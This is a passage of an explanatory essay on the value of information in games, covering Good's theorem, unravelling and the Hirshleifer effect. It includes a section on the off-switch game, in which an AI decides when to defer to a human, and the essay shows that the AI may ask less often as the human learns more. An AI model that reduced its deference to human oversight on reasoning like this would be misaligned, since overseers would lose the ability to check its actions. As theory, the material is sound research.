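# How being predictable to other agents changes an AI's incentive to learn

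## What is information worth to an agent nobody is watching?

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with a piece of information than without it. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. When the information is free and the agent is on its own, the value is never negative, and the British statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof of this in 1967. Game theory, which studies choices that depend on one another, has many cases where the value is negative, because other agents notice that someone has obtained the information and change what they do. The lone agent is the baseline for measuring this effect. AI systems are unusually exposed to it because anyone who has a copy of a program can run it in advance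 and see how it responds.

### Payoffs, policies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An action's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket that has a one-in-four chance of paying 20, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of 5. Economists call payoffs utilities when the numbers already account for the agent's attitude to risk. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

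A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each thing the agent might observe, or in other words a function from observations to actions (Xu 2026, *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*). "Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy. So is "leave the umbrella whatever the forecast", and Good's theorem depends on counting policies like this one, which ignore the observation. A commitment is a choice of policy that the agent cannot revise after it learns more. An ordinary intention is not a commitment, because the agent can drop it when the forecast arrives.

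When several agents interact, the best policy for each may depend on the others' policies. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

The value of information is the expected payoff with the information minus the expected payoff without it, where the agent chooses as well as it can in both cases. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, describe information as a finer ability to tell situations apart. Their decision maker sorts possible situations into groups whose members look alike to it, and must take the same action throughout a group; information splits a group. A used-car buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad ones has to buy both or neither, and an inspection lets the decision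 differ between them. (Berker and colleagues measure the gain as a ratio, not a difference, and ask how large the ratio could be under any nonnegative payoffs. For the car buyer, with good and bad cars equally likely, the answer is 2.)

### Good's theorem

The theorem answers a puzzle about evidence that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts it. Someone is considering a bet on a horse named Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and many other facts. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence. Ayer asked why anyone would then prefer to bet using the probability based on more evidence.

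Good replied in a three-page note that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and expects to do better if the observation might change its choice. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s but left it unpublished, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related one in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

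An agent can accept or decline a bet that pays 10 in one state of the world and loses 12 in another. The two states are equally likely, so without further information the bet is worth half of 10 minus half of 12, or −1. The agent therefore declines and gets 0. If the agent can find out the state before it answers, it has four possible policies, because it can accept or decline in each state.

| Policy | Payoff in the first state | Payoff in the second state | Expected payoff |
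|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Always pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet in the first state, pass in the second | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass in the first state, bet in the second | 0 | −12 | −6 |

An agent that cannot observe the state can choose only from the top two rows, and the better of them is worth 0. An agent that can observe the state can choose from all four rows, because it can always ignore what it learned. Its best option therefore cannot be worse than the best of the top two. Here its best option is worth 5, so the information is also worth 5.

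The general proof has the same shape. Let *s* stand for a state of the world, *e* for a result of the observation and *a* for an action. P(s, e) is the probability of that state and that result together, and u(a, s) is the payoff. The agent that chooses without looking can expect

W₀ = max over a of [ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) · u(a, s) ]

while the agent that looks can pick a separate action for each result, and can expect

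W₁ = Σₑ [ max over a of Σₛ P(s, e) · u(a, s) ].

If a* is the best action without looking, then for each result *e*, the bracket in the second line is at least as large as what a* would earn there, because a* is one of the actions available. Adding up over the results gives W₁ ≥ W₀, with equality only if some single action is best after every result. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give the example of a government that may set a different tax regime in each US state. It can do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must impose a single regime nationwide, because it can choose the same regime everywhere.

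The formula for W₁ also shows that a lone agent of this kind gains nothing by committing to a policy in advance. The sum splits into a separate problem for each result, so the policy the agent would commit to prescribes the same action after each result that the agent would choose once it saw that result.

Information can be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a tipster names the right state 80% of the time. After a tip for the first state, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 on average, and after a tip for the second it is worth −7.6. The agent bets only after a tip for the first state, which comes half the time, so the tipster is worth 2.8 on average. If the tipster is right more than half the time but less than six times in eleven, the bet has a negative expected value after either tip, so the agent never bets and the tip is worth zero. Even with the 80% tipster,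 the agent has a one-in-ten chance of betting on a false tip and losing 12, a loss it would have avoided without the tipster.

Ahmed and Salow point out that the proof does not rely on the agent gaining knowledge. Suppose a person bets on a coin through a computer that can sense the coin's metal, which the person cannot. Programming the computer to bet one way for one metal and another way for another brings the same benefit as finding out the metal, though the person may never learn it. Ahmed and Salow therefore prefer the principle that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so for free, where "the same act whatever the answer" counts as one way of depending on it. On this principle, looking is a good idea when it is a means of making the act depend on the answer.

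### What the proof takes for granted

Information without a fee still isn't free if getting it takes time or means losing other opportunities, both of which Ahmed and Salow count as costs. Schwarz adds the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not after learning who committed the crime. Here the reader's knowledge is part of the outcome, so learning changes the payoff u(a, s).

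The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule (conditioning on what it observed) and then choose the best act, as Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990). Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into the prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. That prisoner should skip the experiment.

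Xu gives a more ordinary example from driving. A truck in the next lane brakes 10% of the time. The chance that a vehicle hidden behind the truck is cutting across is 15% overall, but 60% when the truck brakes. Changing lanes when the truck brakes gains 1 if the way is clear and loses 1 if it is not, while staying put is worth 0. A car that cannot see the truck stays put. A car that sees the truck brake but still uses the 15% figure changes lanes and loses 0.2 on average each time, or 0.02 when averaged over all occasions, including those when the truck doesn't brake. Xu calls this perception without prediction, and its value can be negative. If the car also raises its estimate to 60%, it stays in its lane and loses nothing. In Xu's model, perception together with prediction never has negative value.

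Another assumption is that the possible results of an observation do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions that a viewer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a glance at an odd position makes "even" look twice as likely as "odd", and a glance at an even position does the reverse. The viewer is then offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Before the glance, neither is worth buying, because each is worth only 50 cents. After it, the viewer buys the losing one. The case rests on a disputed claim, that people can have evidence without being able to tell precisely what evidence they have. A viewer who could tell would work out that the hand must be at the middle position. Ahmed and Salow do not try to settle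 the dispute, but argue that a supposed platitude should not depend on it.

Finally, the agent has to rank actions by expected utility, using one definite probability for each event. Some philosophers allow a rational agent to hold a range of probabilities when the evidence is thin. Free information can hurt such an agent if it follows maximin, a cautious rule that ranks each action by its lowest expected value over the range. Suppose a fair coin decides a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails, so its expected value is 1. The agent also knows of an unrelated event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone offers to reveal whether the coin and the event "match", meaning either that the coin landed heads and the event happened or that it landed tails and the event did not. If the agent learns that they match, it must treat heads as being as probable as the event. If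 it learns that they do not, it must treat heads as being as probable as the event not happening. In both cases the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet's lowest expected value drops to −8, and the agent turns down a bet it previously valued at 1.

In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules. They prefer rules that only permit such an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to. Ahmed and Salow find a similar problem for agents that care about the spread of outcomes in ways expected-utility theory forbids. The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they indicate.

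### When the world responds to looking

All of those exceptions can arise without a second agent. The further assumption that most separates a lone agent from one among others is that looking does not change the state of the world in any way that matters. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

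Other agents can make an observation less valuable just by reacting to it. Their actions are part of the state of the world, so if they respond to the agent's looking, the probabilities in W₁ are no longer those in W₀. The agent can still ignore what it learned, but ignoring it no longer earns what it earned before, so the proof fails. The value of information can therefore be negative in games, as Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) recall in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, with reference to the economist Thomas Schelling.

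Other agents' responses depend on what they can see. Suppose a bookmaker offers the bet in the table, loses whatever the agent wins, and can withdraw the offer before the agent answers.

Under *observed looking*, others can tell whether the agent obtained a piece of information, but not necessarily what the agent learned. Suppose the bookmaker sees the agent open an envelope containing the answer but cannot read the letter. An agent that knows the state accepts only when the bet pays 10, so the bookmaker would lose 5 on average by leaving the offer open, and withdraws it. Information that was worth 5 in secret is now worth nothing. The same happens if the bookmaker doesn't watch, as long as it is common knowledge that the agent could freely open the envelope. Mattsson and colleagues construct a similar game, in which an AI adviser privately tells a defender the true state. The attacker never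 sees the message, but knows that the adviser exists and plans for a well-informed defender.

With *readable knowledge*, others can also tell what the agent has learned. A bookmaker who also reads the agent's letter can withdraw the offer in the first state and leave it open in the second, where the agent will decline it anyway. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the adviser can reveal, publicly and verifiably, whether the defender is strong or weak, and the attacker chooses the scale of the attack accordingly.

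An agent has a *readable policy* if others can tell how it will act on what it learns. This is different from seeing the contents of its memory, since a bookmaker who knows every fact the agent knows may still be unable to tell whether it will bet. If a bookmaker can inspect the agent's program and finds that it never uses the letter to decide on bets, the bookmaker has no reason to withdraw the offer, however many envelopes the agent opens.

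An agent can rewrite its policy after others have read it, so making the policy readable does not commit the agent to it. In both of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender does worse with an adviser than without one. The adviser could prevent this by binding itself in advance to say nothing informative. A promise to stay silent would not be enough, because the adviser has a reason to speak once it has seen the state.

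## When does being seen to learn make an agent worse off?

Being seen to learn makes an agent worse off when the knowledge would tempt it to do something that others will guard against, and their precautions hurt it more than the knowledge helps. One example, small enough to work through in full, is the game in which Mattsson and colleagues give a defender a private adviser.

### The guessing game

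The world is in state A or state B, with equal probability. A defender can guess A, guess B or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker who doesn't know the state chooses L or R. The defender may have an AI adviser, which wants whatever the defender wants and always has a reason to tell it the state. The defender and its AI therefore act as a single agent that knows the state only when the AI is present. The table lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

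| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

The attacker gains from L only when the defender guesses correctly, and from R only when the defender declines. The defender would rather face R, unless it is going to guess wrong, in which case it loses 10 whether the attacker plays L or R.

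If the defender does not know the state, a guess is right half the time. Guessing is then worth −3 against R (half of 4 minus half of 10) and −4 against L. Declining is worth 3 against R and 1 against L, so the defender declines. The attacker can work this out and plays R, so the defender gets 3.

If the defender learns the state in secret, the attacker still expects it to decline and plays R. The defender then guesses correctly and gets 4.

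If the attacker knows that the defender has learned the state, it no longer expects the defender to decline. Whichever move the attacker makes, the defender gets 1 more from a correct guess than from declining, so it will guess. The attacker therefore plays L, and the defender gets 2.

An informed defender can do better than this if it can tie its own hands in public. Suppose it has bound itself, in a way the attacker can check, to guess correctly with probability q and to decline otherwise. The attacker then expects q from playing L and 1 − q from playing R, so R is still a best move as long as q is no more than one half. Against R the defender expects

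4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q,

which reaches 3.5 when q is one half. At exactly one half the attacker is indifferent between its two moves, so a cautious defender would set q a little lower and accept a little less. Above one half the attacker switches to L, and the defender's payoff drops to 1 + q, which is never more than 2.

| What the defender knows, and what the attacker knows about it | Attacker's move | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
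|---|---|---|---|
| Defender does not know the state | R | 3 | 1 |
| Defender knows it in secret | R | 4 | 0 |
| Defender knows it, and the attacker knows that | L | 2 | 1 |
| Defender knows it, but has visibly bound itself to guess at most half the time | R | up to 3.5 | at least 0.5 |

Mattsson and colleagues give the 3 and the 2. The 4 and the 3.5 follow from their payoff table but are not in their paper.

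The binding does not have to involve chance. A defender bound to guess when the state is A and to decline when it is B also guesses half the time, and an attacker who doesn't know the state cannot tell when. If the attacker could tell, for example because the defender decided whether to guess by tossing a coin in front of it, the attacker would play L when a guess was coming and R when it was not. The defender would then average 2.5, less than it gets by staying ignorant. An agent can make a binding visible by letting others read the program that will act for it.

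### Where the loss comes from

Knowing the state adds 1 to the defender's payoff against either move. The attacker's switch from R to L lowers that payoff by 2, whether the defender guesses or declines. The information is therefore worth 1 if the defender learns in secret, but −1 if the attacker sees it learn and switches.

The defender cannot bring the attacker back to R by ignoring what it learned, because the attacker chose L based on what an informed defender would be tempted to do. A defender that resists the temptation gets 1, the lowest payoff possible without a wrong guess. Promising to decline does not help either, because breaking the promise would raise the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does.

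Staying ignorant works where the promise fails because it removes the tempting policy. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proves a formal equivalence between having more information and having more policies to choose from. The ignorant defender has three policies that involve no chance: guess A, guess B, or decline. The informed defender chooses one of those three actions in each of two states, so it has nine. For an agent on its own, having more policies can't hurt. Here, an unbound defender will pick one of the added policies, guessing correctly in both states, and the attacker plans around that. Ignorance removes this policy, but it also removes the policy of guessing only in state A, which is worth 3.5 to a defender that can commit to it.

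In this game the attacker gets 1 whether the defender is ignorant or openly informed, so it gains nothing when open information makes the defender worse off. Openly held information can also hurt both sides. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* works through an example from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook. The first player can cooperate or play safe. The second can share or try one of two grabs, each of which works in only one of two equally likely states. If the first player cooperates, sharing gives both players 2. A successful grab gives the second player 3 and the first nothing, and a failed grab gives both nothing. If the second player doesn't know the state, it expects only 1.5 from a grab, so it shares, the first player cooperates, and both get 2. If the second player openly knows the state, it will always choose the grab that works. The first player therefore plays safe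 and gets 1, and the second gets at most 1.5.

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* adds a case to a version of this game in which the second player learns the state secretly. The second player gets 3 if it knows the state while the other player wrongly believes it doesn't, 2 if it is ignorant, and 1 if it is openly informed. The guessing game ranks the three cases in the same order.

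Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, construct games in which information helps both players, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or hurts both. They conclude that the study of games should focus on what players know about one another's knowledge.

### Neyman's objection

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual way of showing that information can hurt is mistaken because it compares the equilibria of two different games. In the guessing game, the 3 comes from a game in which everyone knows that the defender is ignorant, and the 2 comes from a game in which everyone knows that it is informed. The attacker's knowledge therefore changes along with the defender's. Neyman holds that a fair comparison has to put both situations inside one larger game, in which the players are unsure which situation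 they are in. He proves that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that chance decides whether the defender in the guessing game learns the state. The defender learns it with probability r, and the attacker knows r but not whether the defender learned the state. An informed defender will guess and an ignorant one will decline, so the attacker expects a payoff of r from L and 1 − r from R.

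| Chance that the defender is informed | Attacker's move | Payoff if ignorant | Payoff if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one half | R | 3 | 4 |
| More than one half | L | 1 | 2 |

In both rows the informed defender gets 1 more than the ignorant one. The attacker cannot tell whether the defender is informed, so its choice cannot depend on what the defender knows, which is the condition Good's theorem requires. The drop from 3 to 2 appears only in a comparison between an ignorant defender in the first row and an informed defender in the second.

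Neyman's result shows that, for players who maximise expected utility, the loss comes from a change in what others believe about the player, not from knowledge alone. This fits Liu's example, in which the secretly informed player gets 3 instead of 1. Liu also finds an exception for players who have imprecise beliefs and follow the maximin rule. Free evidence can hurt such a player even outside a game, and in a game they can prefer less information even when the other player never finds out that they have more.

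The theorem assumes that everyone else's information stays the same, so it does not cover an agent that others can see learning. When the attacker watches the defender learn the state, the attacker learns something about the defender. The payoffs of 3 and 2 can then be compared within a single game, in which the defender first decides, in plain view, whether to learn the state, and the two then play as before. The defender gets 2 if it learns the state and 3 if it does not, so a defender that can foresee this declines the information, even though it is free.

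It matters a great deal that the attacker can see whether the defender looks. Suppose looking is free but the attacker cannot see it. Looking raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 2 against L and from 3 to 4 against R, so the defender looks. The attacker expects this and plays L, and the defender gets 2. Neyman's theorem holds here, since the defender would do worse by not looking, given the attacker's move. But the defender gets less than it would if the attacker could watch, because it cannot show that it did not look. It can get 4 only if the attacker wrongly believes it is ignorant, or at least thinks this more likely than not.

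The table with the chance r also shows that an unreliable source can be worth more than a reliable one. If the defender is known to learn the state with a chance r below one half, it averages 3 + r without committing to anything. A source that everyone knows works 49% of the time therefore raises the defender's average by 0.49, while one that everyone knows works every time lowers it by 1.

Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people understand why it can help to decline information in public. They paired up participants, showed each pair two games, and let each participant choose whether to find out, for free, which game they were about to play. Participants learned their partner's choice before play began. Kandel and colleagues found that participants recognised that declining the information could lead a partner to play more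 cooperatively, and that they declined it in the way rational players would.

An outsider who controls the information has some power over the result. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. They define the *inducible set* as the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information, and use it to calculate what that information is worth. In the guessing game, a maven who knows the state can produce the payoff of 3 by telling nobody and the payoff of 2 by openly telling the defender. The defender would pay up to 1 to hear the state in secret, and also up to 1 for a guarantee, visible to the attacker, that the maven will not tell it.

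Someone who wants to help players by giving them information has to consider whether they want it. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, by Taneva and Wiseman, studies a setting in which a planner decides what each player will be told, but the players can publicly refuse to look. A planner who doesn't allow for refusals may get a very different result from the one intended, even if the only aim is to make the players better off.

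### Games in which more information is safe

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, being seen to learn cannot make a player worse off than staying ignorant. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, recall this as a known fact. The reason is that a player's equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In symbols, this is

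v = max over own policies p of [ min over the opponent's policies q of u(p, q) ],

where u(p, q) is the player's expected payoff. Information adds to the policies over which the player takes the maximum and leaves the old ones in place. The opponent may respond to the player's looking, but the player can go back to its old policy, which still guarantees the old amount against any response.

In the bookmaker's bet, for example, being seen to open the envelope reduced the value of the information to zero, but not below it. Sometimes a player in a zero-sum game keeps the whole benefit of learning even when seen to learn. Mattsson and colleagues describe two players who each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1. A player who finds it alone keeps all of it, and otherwise each gets half. When neither knows where it is, both average 1/2. If only one player knows, and the other is aware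 of this, the informed player averages 3/4, because the other can't use that awareness to do better.

The guessing game is not zero-sum, and learning the state raises the payoff the defender can guarantee itself but lowers the payoff it gets. The defender can guarantee itself 1 by declining if it doesn't know the state, and 2 by guessing correctly if it does. But by looking, it loses the extra 2 it got while ignorant, when the attacker had its own reasons to play R.

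Bassan and colleagues add, in the 1997 paper, that learning openly is safe in zero-sum games only if the players start from the same beliefs. In other games too, information that would help a player if beliefs were shared can hurt when they differ. In *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, Teneketzis and Castanon (1987) study two players who do not know which of two symmetric games they are in. Each has its own estimate of the odds and wrongly assumes that the other shares it. If the estimates were the same, a player would benefit from learning which game it was, even openly. When they differ, the informed player can lose and the uninformed one can gain. This happens when the informed player had been profiting from the other's move, and the other changes that move after discovering that its opponent is informed.

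Outside zero-sum games, more information helps everyone if there is a single outcome that all the players like best. The condition in *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2001) is that, with the better information, the game has exactly one Pareto optimal payoff profile. A *payoff profile* lists one payoff per player, and it is Pareto optimal if no other achievable profile gives some player more without giving another less. When there is only one such profile, it gives every player at least as much as any other achievable profile does.

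The profile is therefore an equilibrium, since no player could get more by changing its policy. It also gives every player at least as much as any equilibrium with poorer information, because players with better information can achieve the same results by ignoring the extra part. The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria, so the players may still have to coordinate on the best one.

The guessing game fails the condition. The defender's favourite result is 4 for itself and 0 for the attacker, while the attacker can get 1 if the defender settles for 3. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a range of achievable payoffs forms a convex shape with flat sides, and no single profile in it is best for everyone, then some game with exactly that range has a player who would do better in an equilibrium with less information. So once there is any conflict of interest, the range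 of achievable payoffs is not enough to rule out harm from information, though the zero-sum games show that such harm does not occur in every game with a conflict.

### When the agents share a goal

Two agents with the same payoffs always meet the condition, because whatever is best for one is best for the other. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such a pair, a human and an AI assistant. Each observes something about the situation. The AI can then act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide whether to let it act or switch it off. Waiting does not itself lower their payoff. In an earlier version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), the human knew everything the AI knew, and the AI never had a reason to avoid being switched off.

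Garber and colleagues show that if both agents play the best pair of policies available to them, giving either one more information never lowers their expected payoff. But it can change how often the AI waits for the human. Some best pair of policies has the AI always wait if the human knows everything the AI knows, and some best pair has it never wait if the AI knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues prove that between these extremes, the AI can wait less often when the human learns more, although one might expect it to wait more often.

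In their example, the AI has code that will delete files on the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the AI can see the code's type, and only the human can see anything about the version. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

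| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI always to wait and for the human to approve the code only on version 2.0. The code then runs in two of the six cases and gains 3 each time, for an average gain of 1 across all six.

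If the human can now see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A code without asking and to wait for approval only when the code is type B. The human then knows that a request means type B code, and refuses it only on version 1.0. This plan avoids the loss of 5 and accepts the smaller loss of 2, for an average of 4/3. If the AI still waited every time, the human could not tell the types apart and the average would be 7/6. Giving the human more information therefore improves the pair's result, but the AI asks half as often as before.

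Garber and colleagues explain this by treating waiting as a kind of message. A human who knows the AI's policy can infer something about what the AI saw from the fact that it waited. When the human has better information, a different message may be more useful, and sending it may involve less waiting. They find similar reversals when the AI has less information or the human can tell it less, either of which can make the AI wait less often. Letting the AI send one extra message can take it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Adding information or communication does not lower the payoff of a pair that plays optimally, but the change in waiting matters to a designer who wants the AI to keep asking for other reasons, such as doubts about whether its goals match the human's.

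The guarantee about payoffs also depends on the human taking the AI's policy into account. Garber and colleagues consider a human who decides based only on what he or she sees and infers nothing from the fact that the AI waited. Giving this human more information can lower the shared payoff, as a table with different payoffs shows.

| Version | New code | Old code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | 0 |
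| 1.1 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −9 | 0 |

The AI can again see which code it has. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, they approve the code on version 1 machines, where its average payoff is slightly positive, and refuse it on version 2.0. The AI's best response is to wait if the code is new and switch itself off if the code is old. The new code then runs on both version 1 machines, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can also see the second digit, they refuse the code on version 1.1 as well, because the average payoff there is −1 across both kinds of code. The human overlooks that the AI would have waited only with new code, which gains 3 on that version. This refusal lowers the average payoff to 1/2.

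Giving the AI more information cannot lower the payoff when the human's decisions do not depend on what the AI knows or does, because the AI is then in the same position as an agent that nobody is watching.

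## What if others can read what the agent has learned?

In the guessing game, the attacker knows that the defender has learned the state but never learns the state itself. If the attacker could also read what the defender had learned, it could use that information too. This is a separate source of harm, and it can leave the defender worse off for learning even where being seen to learn would otherwise have helped.

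### The card game

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe an example they credit to Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. The first player names a colour, and the second player hears it before naming one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

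If neither player knows the colour, the second does best by naming the colour the first did not. Each then has an even chance of winning $6, for an expected $3. If both know the colour, both name it and each gets $2. They would win more in total by naming different colours ($6 rather than $4), but neither will name a colour they know is wrong.

Suppose that only the first player knows the colour, and the second player is aware of this. If they write down their guesses at the same time, the first player names the true colour and the second can only guess. The first player then averages $4, which is more than it could expect if neither knew, even though the second player knows it has learned the colour. If the first player has to speak first, its guess reveals the colour, so the second player copies it and each gets only $2.

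The first player cannot escape by bluffing now and then, because whenever the second player might disagree with it, it does better to name the true colour. It would have to bind itself visibly to name the wrong colour slightly more than a third of the time. The second player would then go back to naming the opposite colour, and the first would average almost $4. (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give only the $3 and the $2. The other figures follow from the same payoffs.)

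### News that comes too early

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar loss in markets in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). His numerical example starts with people who all own the same amounts of corn, some of it deliverable only if a particular state of the world comes about next year. If only one trader finds out which state is coming, that trader can trade at the old prices and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone finds out, prices adjust at once, nobody has a reason to trade, and expected utility stays at 9.54, so the trader loses the whole private gain when others can read what they have learned.

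Public news does harm if people own different things and have not yet traded. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry, and another will harvest 100 sacks if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before either farmer knows the weather, they can agree to share the harvest, so that each is sure of 50 sacks. If someone publishes a reliable forecast before they make this deal, the farmer who will have the harvest no longer has any reason to share it. Until the forecast comes out, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none.

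Farmers who dislike risk are worse off. If a farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks, the even chance is worth only 25 certain sacks, so each farmer would give up to 25 of their 50 sacks to delay the forecast. Hirshleifer concludes that, in general, a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before they trade. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

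A forecast does no harm if it comes out after the farmers have signed their deal. If it comes out early enough to change what people produce, it can do good, and Hirshleifer accepts that this gain may offset the lost insurance. In his example with production, people can invest in corn for either state, and public news leads them all to invest for the state that is coming. A trader who is the only one to hear the news profits more by continuing to produce corn for the state that will not happen and selling it in advance to people who don't know.

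### Why silence gives the answer away

An agent can't prevent such losses by keeping quiet about what it has learned if it can prove good news and others know that it can. Mattsson and colleagues show this with their game about a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

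| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker has to treat strong and weak defenders alike. It expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it launches a minor attack. The defender gets 2 in either case.

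Suppose an AI knows the defender's strength, shares the defender's goals and can publish proof of what it knows. If the AI planned to say nothing whether or not the defender is strong, the attacker would launch a minor attack, as before. But if the defender is strong, the AI can do better by publishing the proof, because the attacker will then call off the attack and the defender will get 3. The AI therefore publishes the proof whenever the defender is strong.

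The attacker can work this out, so if it hears nothing, it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. An AI with a weak defender can't prevent this, since admitting the weakness would bring the same attack. An AI with a strong defender now has even more reason to speak, because the defender would lose 3 if the AI said nothing. The strong defender gets 3 and the weak one gets −10, so the defender's average is −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI. The attacker's average rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

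The AI never reveals that the defender is weak, yet the result is the same as if the attacker could read its memory. A binding limit on how often the AI speaks would help, because the attacker sticks to a minor attack as long as silence leaves at least a one-in-four chance that the defender is strong. If the AI visibly bound itself to publish proof of strength no more than two-thirds of the time, it could raise the defender's average to about 2.33.

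Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose a product comes in five equally common grades, worth 1 to 5 to a buyer, and each seller can prove its grade. If no seller offered proof, a buyer would pay the average, 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 would rather prove their grade. That leaves grades 1 to 3 unproven, so a buyer would pay 2 for an unproven product, and sellers of grade 3 would rather prove their grade too. The price of an unproven product then drops to 1.5, sellers of grade 2 prove their grade, and a buyer can infer that any product still unproven is grade 1.

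Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in 1980. The proof does not need the step-by-step story. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will withhold data only if the buyer's estimate of the product is still at least as high as the full data justify. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives cannot overestimate products on average. Since the estimates are never too low and are not too high on average, they must be right for every product.

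Milgrom's buyer can also detect when the salesman is withholding information. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

### When silence can pass for ignorance

Unravelling is incomplete if a silent agent might not have the information. Suppose the AI in the strong-or-weak game only sometimes learns the defender's strength and cannot prove when it hasn't. It still publishes proof of strength whenever it can. The attacker's response to silence depends on how likely the AI is to learn the defender's strength.

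| Chance that the AI knows the defender's strength | Attacker's response to silence | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor attack | 2 |
| 1/2 | Minor attack | 2.25 |
| 9/10 | Major attack | −3.65 |
| 1 | Major attack | −3.5 |

The effect changes when the AI learns the defender's strength more than two-thirds of the time. Below that rate, silence is likely enough to mean that the AI doesn't know that the defender benefits from good news and isn't harmed by bad news. Above it, the attacker treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A strong defender whose AI happens not to know its strength suffers that attack too, so the defender does slightly worse when the AI learns nine times in ten than when it always learns.

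*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) relies on the same uncertainty in a model of firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm got bad results or never ran the tests, so they think worse of its product, but not as badly as they would if they knew it was hiding bad results. Firms therefore disclose good results and withhold bad ones.

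### A duty to disclose can discourage testing

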